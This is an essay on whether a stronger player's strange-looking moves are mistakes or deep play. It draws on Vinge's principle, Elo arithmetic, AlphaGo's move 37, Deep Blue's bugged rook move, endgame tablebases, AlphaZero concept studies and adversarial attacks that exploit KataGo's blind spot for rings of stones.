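People could also miss the moment when a machine passes them because they mistake its best moves for blunders. Chess is the usual example because it has simple rules and clear results, but the argument goes back to a problem in writing science fiction. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge once tried to write a story about "the first human with amplified intelligence". Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." To know exactly what such a character would do, an author would have to be equally intelligent. Arbital, a reference site on AI theory to which Yudkowsky contributed, applies the same reasoning to machines.

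### How the argument works

An amateur who could predict, without a computer's help, every move a strong chess program would make could play as well as the program by making those moves. So if the program is the better player, the amateur cannot predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states more generally that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Even the people who built Deep Blue could not predict exactly what it would play.

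A chess player who could always recognise the best move could also find it, by considering each of the thirty or forty legal moves in a typical position. An amateur who plays worse than the program must therefore sometimes prefer another move to the program's, even after seeing both, and so think the program has made a mistake. A move the amateur didn't predict need not look bad, since people often recognise a good idea they failed to find themselves. How often the program's moves look like mistakes, and how bad they look, depends on how far apart the two players are in skill.

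A reader commenting on Arbital's page objects that a person could predict the program's moves by working through its calculations on paper. This is true in theory, but the reader concedes that it would take far too long. If a program examines a hundred million positions a second, a person checking one position a second would need about three years to reproduce each second of its search. The principle concerns what people can predict with their own judgement in the time they have.

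The amateur can still be confident that the program will win. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which moves a more capable agent will make but confident of the outcome. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky gives the example of a friend driving him to the airport through a city unfamiliar to him. He can't predict the next turn, but he knows they will reach the airport because his friend knows the way and wants him to catch his flight. He would still predict this if the friend lived in another part of the city, even though every turn might be different.

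Arbital shows how unusual this is with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the amateur writes down how likely each legal move seems, and RandomBlue picks a move at random using those probabilities. In any given position, the amateur assigns the same probabilities to both players' moves, yet expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that the amateur thought only 2% likely, it has probably found something the amateur missed, and the amateur's prospects are worse than they seemed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, the move is probably just bad.

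A comment on Yudkowsky's *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) makes a similar point about an opponent who chooses every move at random. Almost anyone can predict that this player will lose, even though nobody can predict its next move. So unpredictability is not in itself a sign of strength, and an unexpected move is worrying only if there is already some reason to think the player is good.

### Where better moves can go unseen

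The argument applies only in rich domains, which have too many possible strategies for an observer to survey, so the observer may miss better ones. Tic-tac-toe is too small, because anyone who knows the basic strategy can play it perfectly. Even a superintelligence could only draw against such a player, and a move that looked like a mistake would be one. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* adds that extra computing power must be able to improve on the best solution found so far. Guessing a long random password fails this condition despite the enormous number of possibilities. One guess is right and all the others are equally useless, so a more intelligent guesser has no partial success to improve on.

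In a rich domain, an agent may be cognitively uncontainable, meaning that an observer cannot hold all of its possible strategies in mind. This depends on the domain as well as the agent. Yudkowsky explains in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be quite sure that it won't knock the board over. He warns that the domain may be larger than it seems. A tic-tac-toe program would no longer be playing in a small domain if it could get online and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

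An agent can surprise people without being more intelligent than they are. It may search among strategies that people find hard to think about and still be less competent overall. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things can be understood this way. These anecdotes are therefore poor evidence that a system has passed the human level.

Sometimes people could not recognise a good strategy even if they saw it. Yudkowsky imagines showing the plans for an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. This person would understand running river water over the walls, but the plans would look like nonsense because the machine relies on physics that nobody knew then. Yudkowsky calls this *strong* cognitive uncontainability. It is most likely where people don't know all the rules, as in engineering or human psychology. Chess players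 know all the rules, so they can often work out after the game why a strange move was good.

### Stronger is not the same as flawless

When a strong player makes an odd move, the mistake may be the player's or the spectator's. It is the spectator's if the player is efficient relative to them, which means that the spectator cannot predict a better move than the one the player makes. If the spectator prefers move X and an efficient player chooses move Y, then X is worse than it looked or Y is better. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* compares this to the stock market. Share prices are often wrong, but someone who claims to reliably predict 10% monthly moves in large companies' shares is almost certainly mistaken. Similarly, an efficient player can make errors, as long as the spectator cannot tell in advance what they will be.

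The same player can be efficient relative to one person and not to another. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* contrasts chess programs from 1985 and 2015. A moderately strong amateur could sometimes beat the older program, and might notice that it moved its queen too often. The amateur could not detect any such habit in the newer program without a computer's help, and could explain its moves only by saying that they were likely to lead to a win, though a grandmaster with hours to study the position might do better.

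Efficiency is a much higher standard than superiority. A player could beat an amateur in every game and still mishandle one kind of endgame in a way that the amateur could predict. Arbital's entry on efficiency acknowledges that an apparent mistake could be a real one even when the chess program making it was far stronger than any human. Similarly, large companies can do things that no individual could, but outsiders often recognise a company's mistake years before the company corrects it, and its share price may jump when it finally dismisses a chief executive.

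Yudkowsky himself applied the idea too confidently. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016), he laughed at the professionals who thought that the Go program AlphaGo was making mistakes. After it lost a game, he added that it seemed to play mostly "stupid" moves that were too clever for humans to understand, and a few that were "actually stupid", and he described it as "superhuman with bugs". A system can therefore be superhuman overall and still make real mistakes, so its strength does not show that a particular move was good.

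A reader commenting on Arbital's efficiency entry argues that little depends on whether an AI is smarter than people in *every* way, because a system could be very valuable or very dangerous while still making errors that people can predict. This seems right, and it also limits the foolish-move argument. If a system is much better at some tasks than others, observers would have to establish that it is efficient at each kind of task before dismissing their own doubts about its choices there.

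### Weighing odd moves against results

Results can help to decide whether a player is strong, and in chess the usual way to summarise them is the Elo rating. This is a number for playing strength, calculated from game results, whose differences predict expected scores. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score is:

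E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 400 points raises it to about 0.91, and 800 points to about 0.99. After each game, a player's rating goes up if they scored better than expected and down if they scored worse.

Yudkowsky's short story *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* (2025) uses the formula to show that a player is overrating his chances. Mr Humman, a club player in a small town, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting master. A neighbour, Tessa, replies that masters of this rank are rated at least 2400, so he would need a rating of about 2330, far above his real strength. He turns down her offer of a bet at three-to-one odds, which would earn him an average of 60 cents per dollar staked if he really had a 40% chance.

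An invented example shows how to weigh odd moves against results. A spectator wants to know whether a player is strong (400 rating points above the opponents) or weak (level with them). To this spectator, 10% of a strong player's moves and 25% of a weak player's moves look bad. The spectator picks five moves at random, and all five look bad, but the player then wins ten games in a row. If there are no draws, a strong player has a 0.91 chance of winning each game and a weak player 0.5.

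| Evidence | Chance if the player is strong | Chance if the player is weak | What the evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five moves, all odd | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,024 | Weak, by about 98 to 1 |
| Ten straight wins | About 39 in 100 | 1 in 1,024 | Strong, by about 395 to 1 |
| Both together | About 1 in 259,000 | About 1 in 1,049,000 | Strong, by about 4 to 1 |

If each move and result is treated as independent, five odd moves are about 98 times as likely from a weak player as from a strong one, because each is 2.5 times as likely. Ten wins are about 395 times as likely from a strong player, because each is about 1.82 times as likely. Together, the ten wins and five odd moves are about 4 times as likely from a strong player (395 divided by 98).

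The wins outweigh the odd moves, but only just. A spectator who first thought "strong" and "weak" equally likely should now put the chance of "strong" at about 80%, and one who started at 10% should now put it at about 31%. If the player had lost one of the ten games, the evidence would have favoured "weak" by about 2.5 to 1.

Multiplying these numbers assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent for a player of a given strength. But the five odd moves might all belong to one plan that the spectator doesn't understand, in which case they would count for little more than one odd move, or 2.5 to 1 instead of 98 to 1. Or the player might have won all ten games by using the same trap on the same opponent. The wins would then count for little more than one win, and the evidence would favour "weak" by about 54 to 1. The calculation also treats how the moves look as independent of the results,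 although a move that really is bad makes a loss more likely.

The spectator's random choice of moves also matters, because people tend to remember the odd moves and forget the ordinary ones, each of which is slight evidence that the player is strong. Five odd moves among thirty would be almost neutral evidence, because one in six is between the rates for strong and weak players.

### Excusing any mistake

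The odd moves in this example are still slight evidence that the player is weak. They would be evidence of strength only if strong players made *more* odd-looking moves than weak ones. This could happen if the spectator judged moves by convention and weak players followed convention closely, but someone would need to show that it does.

Expecting a stronger player's moves to be surprising is easily confused with treating surprising moves as proof of strength. In a passage that a reader quotes from *Expected Creative Surprises*, Yudkowsky says of playing a superior opponent that "the more the player's actual action surprises me, the more confident I become" of losing. This is reasonable because he already knows that the opponent is better. Someone who doesn't know that cannot use the surprise to establish it, because a beginner's moves may be just as surprising.

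*The way AGI wins could look very stupid* (2023) suggests that an AI's winning strategies would probably look dumb to people, as many of the moves of early chess computers did. A commenter replies that the old programs' ugly moves came from their limitations, and that the programs won anyway because they could calculate better than people. On this view, the moves looked bad because they often were bad. Another commenter defends the essay by pointing to speedruns, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, using methods that work but can look insane to casual players. Both patterns seem possible, and a move's appearance alone is not enough to tell which one applies.

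If results didn't count, defenders of a system could explain each apparent blunder as a plan too deep for the critics to follow, and no move could prove them wrong. *Belief in Intelligence* avoids this by treating the claim that a player is stronger as a prediction about results. Yudkowsky imagines Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so he would make the same guesses about how each would move. But his belief that Kasparov is better is still testable, because it predicts that Kasparov will usually win.

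People can explain away results as well as moves. When Humman loses to the master in Yudkowsky's story, he admits that he first took the master's early castling for a mistake, but he blames the loss mostly on luck. He saw no danger until his last rook was gone. The master was actually holding back to make the game last longer, so that Humman might learn something. A reader who plays chess objects that beginners are routinely advised to castle early, so even a weak player would hardly question the move. The example is poor, but the mistake it illustrates is believable. Luck is a reasonable explanation for a single loss, but a much weaker one after ten losses.

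Judging by results requires knowing what the player is trying to achieve. If the friend's car arrives at a beach instead of the airport, the friend may be a bad driver or may have wanted to go to the beach. A predictable outcome also isn't enough to show intelligence. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that a pinball takes an unpredictable path but always ends up in the hole at the bottom, and asks whether that makes gravity intelligent. Another replies that the probabilities for each bounce are enough to predict where the ball will end up, without assuming a goal. Probabilities for each of Kasparov's moves would not be enough to predict that he wins.

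Arbital argues that people could sometimes recognise intelligence without knowing an agent's final goal. If they found an alien machine with superconducting cables, they could infer that it was built to move electricity efficiently, whatever the electricity was for. But this inference still relies on a smaller goal that people understand, and a way of checking that the cables achieve it. The approach would help much less with a machine whose parts had no purpose anyone could identify.

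### When skill does not decide the result

Confidence in the outcome also assumes that skill can determine it. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023), Heninger and Johnson of AI Impacts question this for chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than guesses based on the local climate. Better measurements help little. If errors doubled every day, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only ten days. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable, so even unlimited intelligence could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.

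Heninger and Johnson argue that there is a low limit on how well any system can do some tasks, including some important ones. They do not deny that machines could greatly outperform people at many tasks. They think chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. Even in chaotic systems, though, a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed.

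One reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* is that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room at 20°C without a weather forecast because it responds to the temperature as it changes. This is a good answer for tasks that allow such corrections, but not when the task is the forecast itself. Beyond the limit of what anyone can predict, a superintelligence would do no better than a competent meteorologist, so nobody could tell them apart by their results.

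Luck similarly weakens the evidence from results. Suppose a strong player beats an average one only 55% of the time in a game with a lot of chance. Ten straight wins would then favour "strong" by about 2.6 to 1 instead of 395 to 1. This would barely cancel one odd move from the earlier example, and an observer would need far more games to reach the same confidence.

A large handicap can also stop the better player from winning. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that even superhuman chess ability cannot make up for a missing queen. This limits how confident we can be that the stronger player will win, but it does not refute Vinge's Principle, which is about predicting moves. Elo ratings predict results from the normal starting position and do not measure how many rating points a queen is worth.

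The size of the handicap a better player can overcome also depends on how it plays. A standard chess program chooses its moves as if the opponent will reply well. A grandmaster who gave a novice a queen's head start would instead steer for complicated positions in which the novice was likely to blunder. Arbital suggests that a superhuman Go player might beat the best human even after giving away two stones, and that a sufficiently capable AI might overcome much greater disadvantages in the real world. The second claim is far more speculative, because nobody has a rating formula for conflicts in which one side starts with more money, equipment or people. Winning despite a large handicap is stronger evidence of skill than an ordinary win, and losing with one is little evidence of weakness.

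### Can one number describe skill?

Another of Humman's defences against Tessa is that a "simple little number" cannot describe a chess player. Some players are better at particular tactics and others at building solid positions, and everyone plays worse after a bad night's sleep. He concludes that no top-tier player is really better than another, and he counts himself among the top tier.

Tessa answers that ratings work because results are mostly transitive, and that they do not require a single quantity inside each player's head. If one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, the first will probably beat the third. Under the rating formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If the first player leads the second by 400 points, and the second leads the third by 400, the odds between the first and the third are a hundred to one, or an expected score of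 0.99. We know that this is roughly true of chess only from the record of games. Tessa adds that differences in particular skills mostly favour the same player, so a stronger player tends to be better at several kinds of tactics.

Ratings can fail to predict results when three players beat each other in a circle. Suppose A beats B in 75% of their games, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 75%. If they all play each other equally often, each wins half their games, so they end up with the same rating. The rating formula then predicts an even contest for every pair, although one player in each pair wins 75% of the games.

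A commenter on the story cites a 2020 paper by Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind, *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, which suggests that better strategies generally beat worse ones, but strategies of about equal skill can beat each other in such circles. These circles become less common as play approaches perfection. So Humman is right that style matters between well-matched players, but he and the master are not well matched. Another commenter expects style to matter a lot among the best human players, because they are close in skill.

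apriiori's *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, a blog post written in reply, criticises Tessa's assumption that one move is simply better than another. Elite players prepare for particular opponents. They may choose an opening that a computer rates as worse by almost a third of a pawn because they expect the opponent not to know it. A move that loses against perfect play can even be the best choice, if no human could find the winning reply. This gives an observer another reason to be careful about apparent mistakes, because a move may be worse in general and right against the person across the board. apriiori still accepts that ratings mostly work.

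One of the story's readers describes a perfect player with an unimpressive rating. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, as most chess players believe, this player could offer a draw at the start of every game and, if the offer was declined, make only moves that kept the position level and gave the opponent few chances to go wrong. It would never make a mistake in the strict sense, but if it drew with beginners and champions alike, its rating would settle near the average of its opponents' ratings. A rating measures how well a player scores against its opponents, not how close its moves are to perfection.

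In the second half of the story, Humman argues that intelligence, like chess skill, is not a single line, so nothing could be truly smarter than a human. Tessa replies that this argument would also prove that he is no smarter than a squirrel. Her reply is effective against the claim that no mind can be smarter than another. It works best when one side is better at almost everything, as people are compared with squirrels. It works less well for a machine that is better than people at some tasks and worse at others, because its rank depends on how the tasks are weighted. Chess players can test whether one number is enough to describe their skill because they have a vast record of games against each other, but there is no agreed set of contests for testing this about intelligence in general.

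## What chess and Go show about judging a stronger player

We can use chess and Go to test the argument about foolish-looking moves, because every game has a result and stronger programs can later check the moves. Several odd moves by machines turned out to be excellent, but others were mistakes, including one that a world champion thought came from deep calculation.

### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, four games to one at Go in Seoul. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's. Professionals normally played this kind of move, called a "shoulder hit", nearer the edge, because playing it so high seemed to give the opponent too much territory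 along the side.

One English-language commentator said he had thought the move was a mistake. He may have suspected an error in relaying it, since Google Arts & Culture describes a commentator double-checking his screens, though retellings usually take him to mean a mistake by AlphaGo. Go players also disagreed. In a forum thread from the day of the game, pookpooi and Uberdude's *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, one post repeats a rumour that Chinese professionals had laughed at one of AlphaGo's moves. A reply suggests that Takemiya Masaki, a Japanese champion who liked to build in the centre, would have approved of the shoulder hit.

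The best evidence that the move was good came three years later from KataGo, a stronger Go program. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo would have exchanged one other pair of moves first and then played on the same point. This is stronger evidence than AlphaGo's win, because the game lasted 211 moves and we can infer little about any one of them from the result. But KataGo learned in much the same way as AlphaGo, so both could misjudge the move in the same way.

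DeepMind put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, in a statement that History of Information reprints. It gave the same figure for one of Lee's own moves in game 4. The figure measures only how unusual a move is, so a terrible move could score just as low.

Commentators had trouble with the rest of game 2 as well. The Future of Life Institute's *The Human Dethroning Continues* reports that many of them suspected errors in moves that later gave AlphaGo an advantage. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reports that AlphaGo's estimate of its own chances was high from about the middle of the game, while professionals could not tell who was ahead. Lee seems to have been less puzzled than the spectators, since he said afterwards that he had never felt he was leading.

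### Winning by half a point

Late in its games, AlphaGo often played moves that gave up points for no apparent gain, which professionals called slack. These moves make sense because AlphaGo chose moves that kept its chance of winning high, as estimated by one of its neural networks, regardless of the margin of victory. In the Seoul match, White received 7.5 extra points for moving second, so no game could be drawn, and a win by half a point counted as much as a win by fifty.

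Suppose that one move leads to a half-point win 95% of the time, and another leads to a fifteen-point win 90% of the time. AlphaGo would choose the first because it wins more often. That move might be an extra stone protecting a group that was probably safe already, and a spectator counting points would call it a mistake that gave up about fourteen points.

A half-point loss to such a program therefore does not mean that the human nearly won. The program may have been securely ahead for hours and given up points it did not need to win.

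The program's estimates of its chance of winning can help show whether this explanation fits a particular slack move. If the estimate stays level after the move, the explanation fits, but if it falls, the move was probably an error. The commentary in *Challenge Match* by Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo beat in 2015, gives AlphaGo's estimates alongside the judgement of professionals, so readers can check moves this way.

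AlphaGo's early moves could look soft too, even when it played against itself. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, a commentary on those games, Fan assures readers that one move is "no misprint" and says that another would strike professionals as soft. Maximizing the chance of winning is a less obvious explanation for such moves this early, because neither side has a lead to protect.

### Mistakes that looked like depth

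In the first game of his 1997 rematch against IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov was winning when the computer made a rook move with no visible purpose. It resigned one move later. Kasparov and his assistants studied the position that evening. According to Frederic Friedel, one of the assistants, they found that the more natural move would have lost to a forced checkmate more than twenty moves away, and they took the odd move as a sign that Deep Blue had calculated that far ahead.

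Fifteen years later Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's builders, told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had caused the move. The program had failed to choose a move and had played a random legal one instead. The engineers fixed the bug the next day. The checkmate that Kasparov's team found was real, which made their theory convincing, but it was not why the computer moved its rook.

How much this affected the match is less certain. Silver suggests the move led Kasparov to overestimate Deep Blue. Kasparov's complaints at the time were mainly about game 2, in which the computer passed up a chance to win pawns and played quiet moves that shut down his counterplay. He resigned that game, and his team told him the next day that he could have forced a draw. He said the computer's play had impressed him so much that he hadn't thought there was an escape. Deep Blue won the match by one point,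 so a draw in game 2 would have tied the match if the other results had stayed the same.

The fourth game of Lee's match caused the opposite confusion, because spectators had learned to respect AlphaGo's strange moves and now it was playing badly. On move 78 Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the centre. According to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, AlphaGo's reply on move 79 was a mistake. WGBH's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016), citing his tweets, reports that the program's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70% and did not collapse until around move 87. *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*, a copy of The Verge's report, says that commentators wondered whether the baffling moves were mistakes or "just unusual strategies" that would pay off later.

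A program that maximises its chance of winning can also play ridiculous-looking moves when it is losing. If every sensible move probably loses, it may rate a crude threat just as highly, even though the threat works only if the opponent overlooks the obvious reply. A professional would expect Lee to see the reply and would probably resign. The moves that looked worst were therefore not necessarily the ones that lost AlphaGo the game. It made the decisive error earlier, while its estimate still put it ahead.

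Experts disagree about whether Lee's move was good. Michael Redmond, a top-ranked American professional, called it "really brilliant" after the game (beSUCCESS), but by the next day he had reviewed the game and was convinced that the move did not work (Garlock, 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). In a forum thread, *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (apetresc, 2016), one poster says that two professional commentators could not make the move work against correct answers, though the Chinese champion Gu Li reportedly called it divine. Solomon, in the same thread, thinks it was still Lee's best choice because it was the most complicated and the most likely to make AlphaGo make a mistake. KataGo's later analysis supports the doubters, since KataGo would have kept "a comfortable lead" (AI Sensei, 2020, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)*).

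According to DW, Lee said he had found two weaknesses in AlphaGo: it had more trouble playing Black, and it responded badly to unexpected moves. DeepMind's data offer some support for the first claim. According to the official commentary, quoted in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (Garlock, 2016), the program clearly preferred White.

Accounts of game 5 conflict too. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) suggests that an early AlphaGo move that seemed wrong at the time may have been "creative and effective". During the game, however, Hassabis tweeted that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake because it did not know a standard tactic. AlphaGo still won, and it had also recovered from a real error in game 1, after which Lee was leading, according to slides from a talk at the University of Alberta (2016).

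### Positions with a known answer

In most positions, the only way to check a strong program is to use a stronger one, which might also be wrong. Chess endgames with few pieces are an exception because computers have solved them completely. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) describes how an endgame tablebase, a table of these solutions, is built. A computer starts from every possible checkmate and works backwards. A position is a win if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent can win. When the computer can label no more positions, the rest are draws. Tables for up to six pieces, counting the kings, are fairly manageable, while those for seven need more than a hundred terabytes.

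Some of these solutions are far beyond human understanding. In one seven-piece ending, a queen and pawn can force checkmate against a rook, bishop and knight, but it takes 549 moves against the best defence. During most of those moves, a grandmaster cannot tell that the winning side is making progress. The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier record-length win of more than 200 moves and wrote that a grandmaster understands such moves no better than a beginner. Under tournament rules, the 549-move win would probably end as a draw, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

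Tablebases contain the clearest examples of perfect moves that look aimless. They also show that knowing all the rules isn't always enough to understand a good move, even after seeing it played. An expert can confirm each move by looking it up and still have no explanation shorter than the table itself.

Perfect answers also let researchers measure human error precisely. Anderson and colleagues took about 200 million games between amateurs on an internet chess server and a million from international tournaments, and kept the positions with six pieces or fewer. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They excluded lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. This left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by tournament players.

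The best single predictor of a blunder was the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they call the position's blunder potential, β. A simple formula roughly fits how often people go wrong:

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

Here c is how many times more likely a player is to choose a given sound move than a given blunder. It is about 15 for the online players and 100 for the tournament players. If half the legal moves are blunders, the formula predicts the online players will blunder about 6% of the time and the tournament players 1%. If nine in ten are blunders, the predicted rates rise to about 38% and 8%.

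Difficulty mattered so much that players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did in positions with 0.3. Anderson and colleagues then trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered, using equal numbers of blunders and sound moves so that guessing would be right half the time. The program was 75% accurate using measures of difficulty but only 55% accurate using the two players' ratings, and adding the ratings to the difficulty measures did not improve its accuracy. Skill still matters, because the player's rating alone gave 62% accuracy when they compared decisions in the same position. But an observer who sees one blunder without knowing how hard the position was learns very little about the player.

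In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. They already had a forced win and the blunder could only turn it into a draw, so they were not setting traps. Someone who judged players by these positions alone would rank the weaker players higher.

Anderson and colleagues also showed 720 visitors to chess forums pairs of positions and asked them in which one White had blundered. The visitors saw the board, the players' ratings and the time left, but not the moves. They were right 69% of the time, against 79% for the program. Unlike the visitors, the program had help from the tablebase.

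Even a perfect table misses some of what matters between human players. It scores two moves the same if both keep a draw, even when one sets the opponent much harder problems. Ordinary engines can mislead in a similar way. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (2026) reports that results are reproducibly skewed in positions that engines assess as equal.

### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Some moves may look strange to experts at first but still be learnable. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such moves in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

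AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues searched those numbers for patterns, which they call concepts, that went with particular plans. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which suggested that it might be new to people. They also required it to be teachable, meaning that another AI system without the concept had to improve after seeing examples.

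The researchers tested concepts from AlphaZero on four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700. Each player first tried to find the best move in puzzles built around three or four concepts, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

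| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each phase | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle.

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could drive it away, then retreated it to a square it could have reached directly. The detour tempted the opponent to advance the pawn, which weakened the king's position and made a later queen sacrifice possible. A grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the second square, which looks like a faster way to do the same thing. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". In another position, AlphaZero planned to push a pawn in front of its own king, and the grandmaster called the idea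 "not natural".

This is good evidence that some of a superhuman player's odd moves make sense to experts once they have seen the reasoning. It is weaker evidence that the lessons caused the whole improvement. The study had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero, not whether its move was best. Schut and colleagues note that grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

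The results do not show that most of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable, because the researchers had already discarded concepts that another machine could not learn. The pupils were also some of the strongest players in the world, and an amateur might not have understood the explanations any better than the moves.

### A superhuman program that loses to a weak one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to make KataGo, a strong Go program, lose almost every game. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves in those games, and it could query KataGo's network for its response to any position.

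The first adversary exploited a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game when the computer scoring rules favoured the adversary. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing early and trained a new adversary, which found a real weakness in KataGo's play.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group, and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and it didn't recognise the danger until it was too late to save the ring, often only one move before the capture. An amateur could see the threat much earlier.

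The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. More calculation helped KataGo only somewhat. It still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs.

The results therefore form a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This is a large exception to the pattern Czarnecki and colleagues suggested, in which such circles fade as players improve. It also shows how a rating can mislead, since the Elo formula, applied to the 1,000 games alone, would place the adversary more than 600 points above KataGo.

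People could copy the method without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the paper, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players later beat several other leading Go programs the same way.

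Whether KataGo still counts as superhuman depends on what its human opponents are allowed to know. It outplays every professional who plays ordinary Go, but a strong amateur who has studied the ring attack can beat it consistently. This weakness stayed hidden through years of public use, and Wang and colleagues needed a computer search to find it. One LessWrong post's conclusion, stated in its title, that there are probably no superhuman Go AIs therefore seems too strong. Still, competitors normally prepare for particular opponents, and a comparison that forbids this favors KataGo.

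KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program with a slightly different version of the same attack.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, after much more training. The second was an arms race in which an adversary and a version of KataGo took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old type misjudged large rings because it could only judge groups of stones locally. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

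| Defended program | Positions examined per move (roughly) | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four adversaries in the table used a ring of stones in some form. Another adversary beat the December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games with a new tactic that led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. This tactic worked less well when KataGo calculated more.

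The defences made attacks harder. They protected well against attacks the program had already seen, and one new adversary won 81% of games against the arms-race program at a low search setting but only 4% when that program searched more. But the defended programs did not learn the general idea of a ring, which Tseng and colleagues say a novice can pick up easily. Since the vision transformer failed too, the researchers suspect the cause may be learning by self-play, where a program plays only opponents with the same blind spots as its own.

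An observer who had seen KataGo beat professionals a thousand times would have correctly expected it to win the next ordinary game, but would have badly misjudged how it would handle the ring. In Yudkowsky's terms, KataGo is not efficient relative to an amateur in these positions, because the amateur can point to a better move in advance. After AlphaGo's loss to Lee, a member of its team had already described this difficulty, saying that it is hard to know where holes in the program's knowledge will occur, and hard to find them "from internal evaluations alone", according to beSUCCESS.

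### Rating players that no human can challenge

Chess engines are now so strong that games against people are almost useless for judging which engine is better. Rating organisations therefore have engines play each other thousands of times, with equal hardware and time limits, and calculate the ratings that best fit the results. These ratings only compare engines with each other. Someone has to link them to the human scale, for example through old games between engines and people, to make them look like human ratings.

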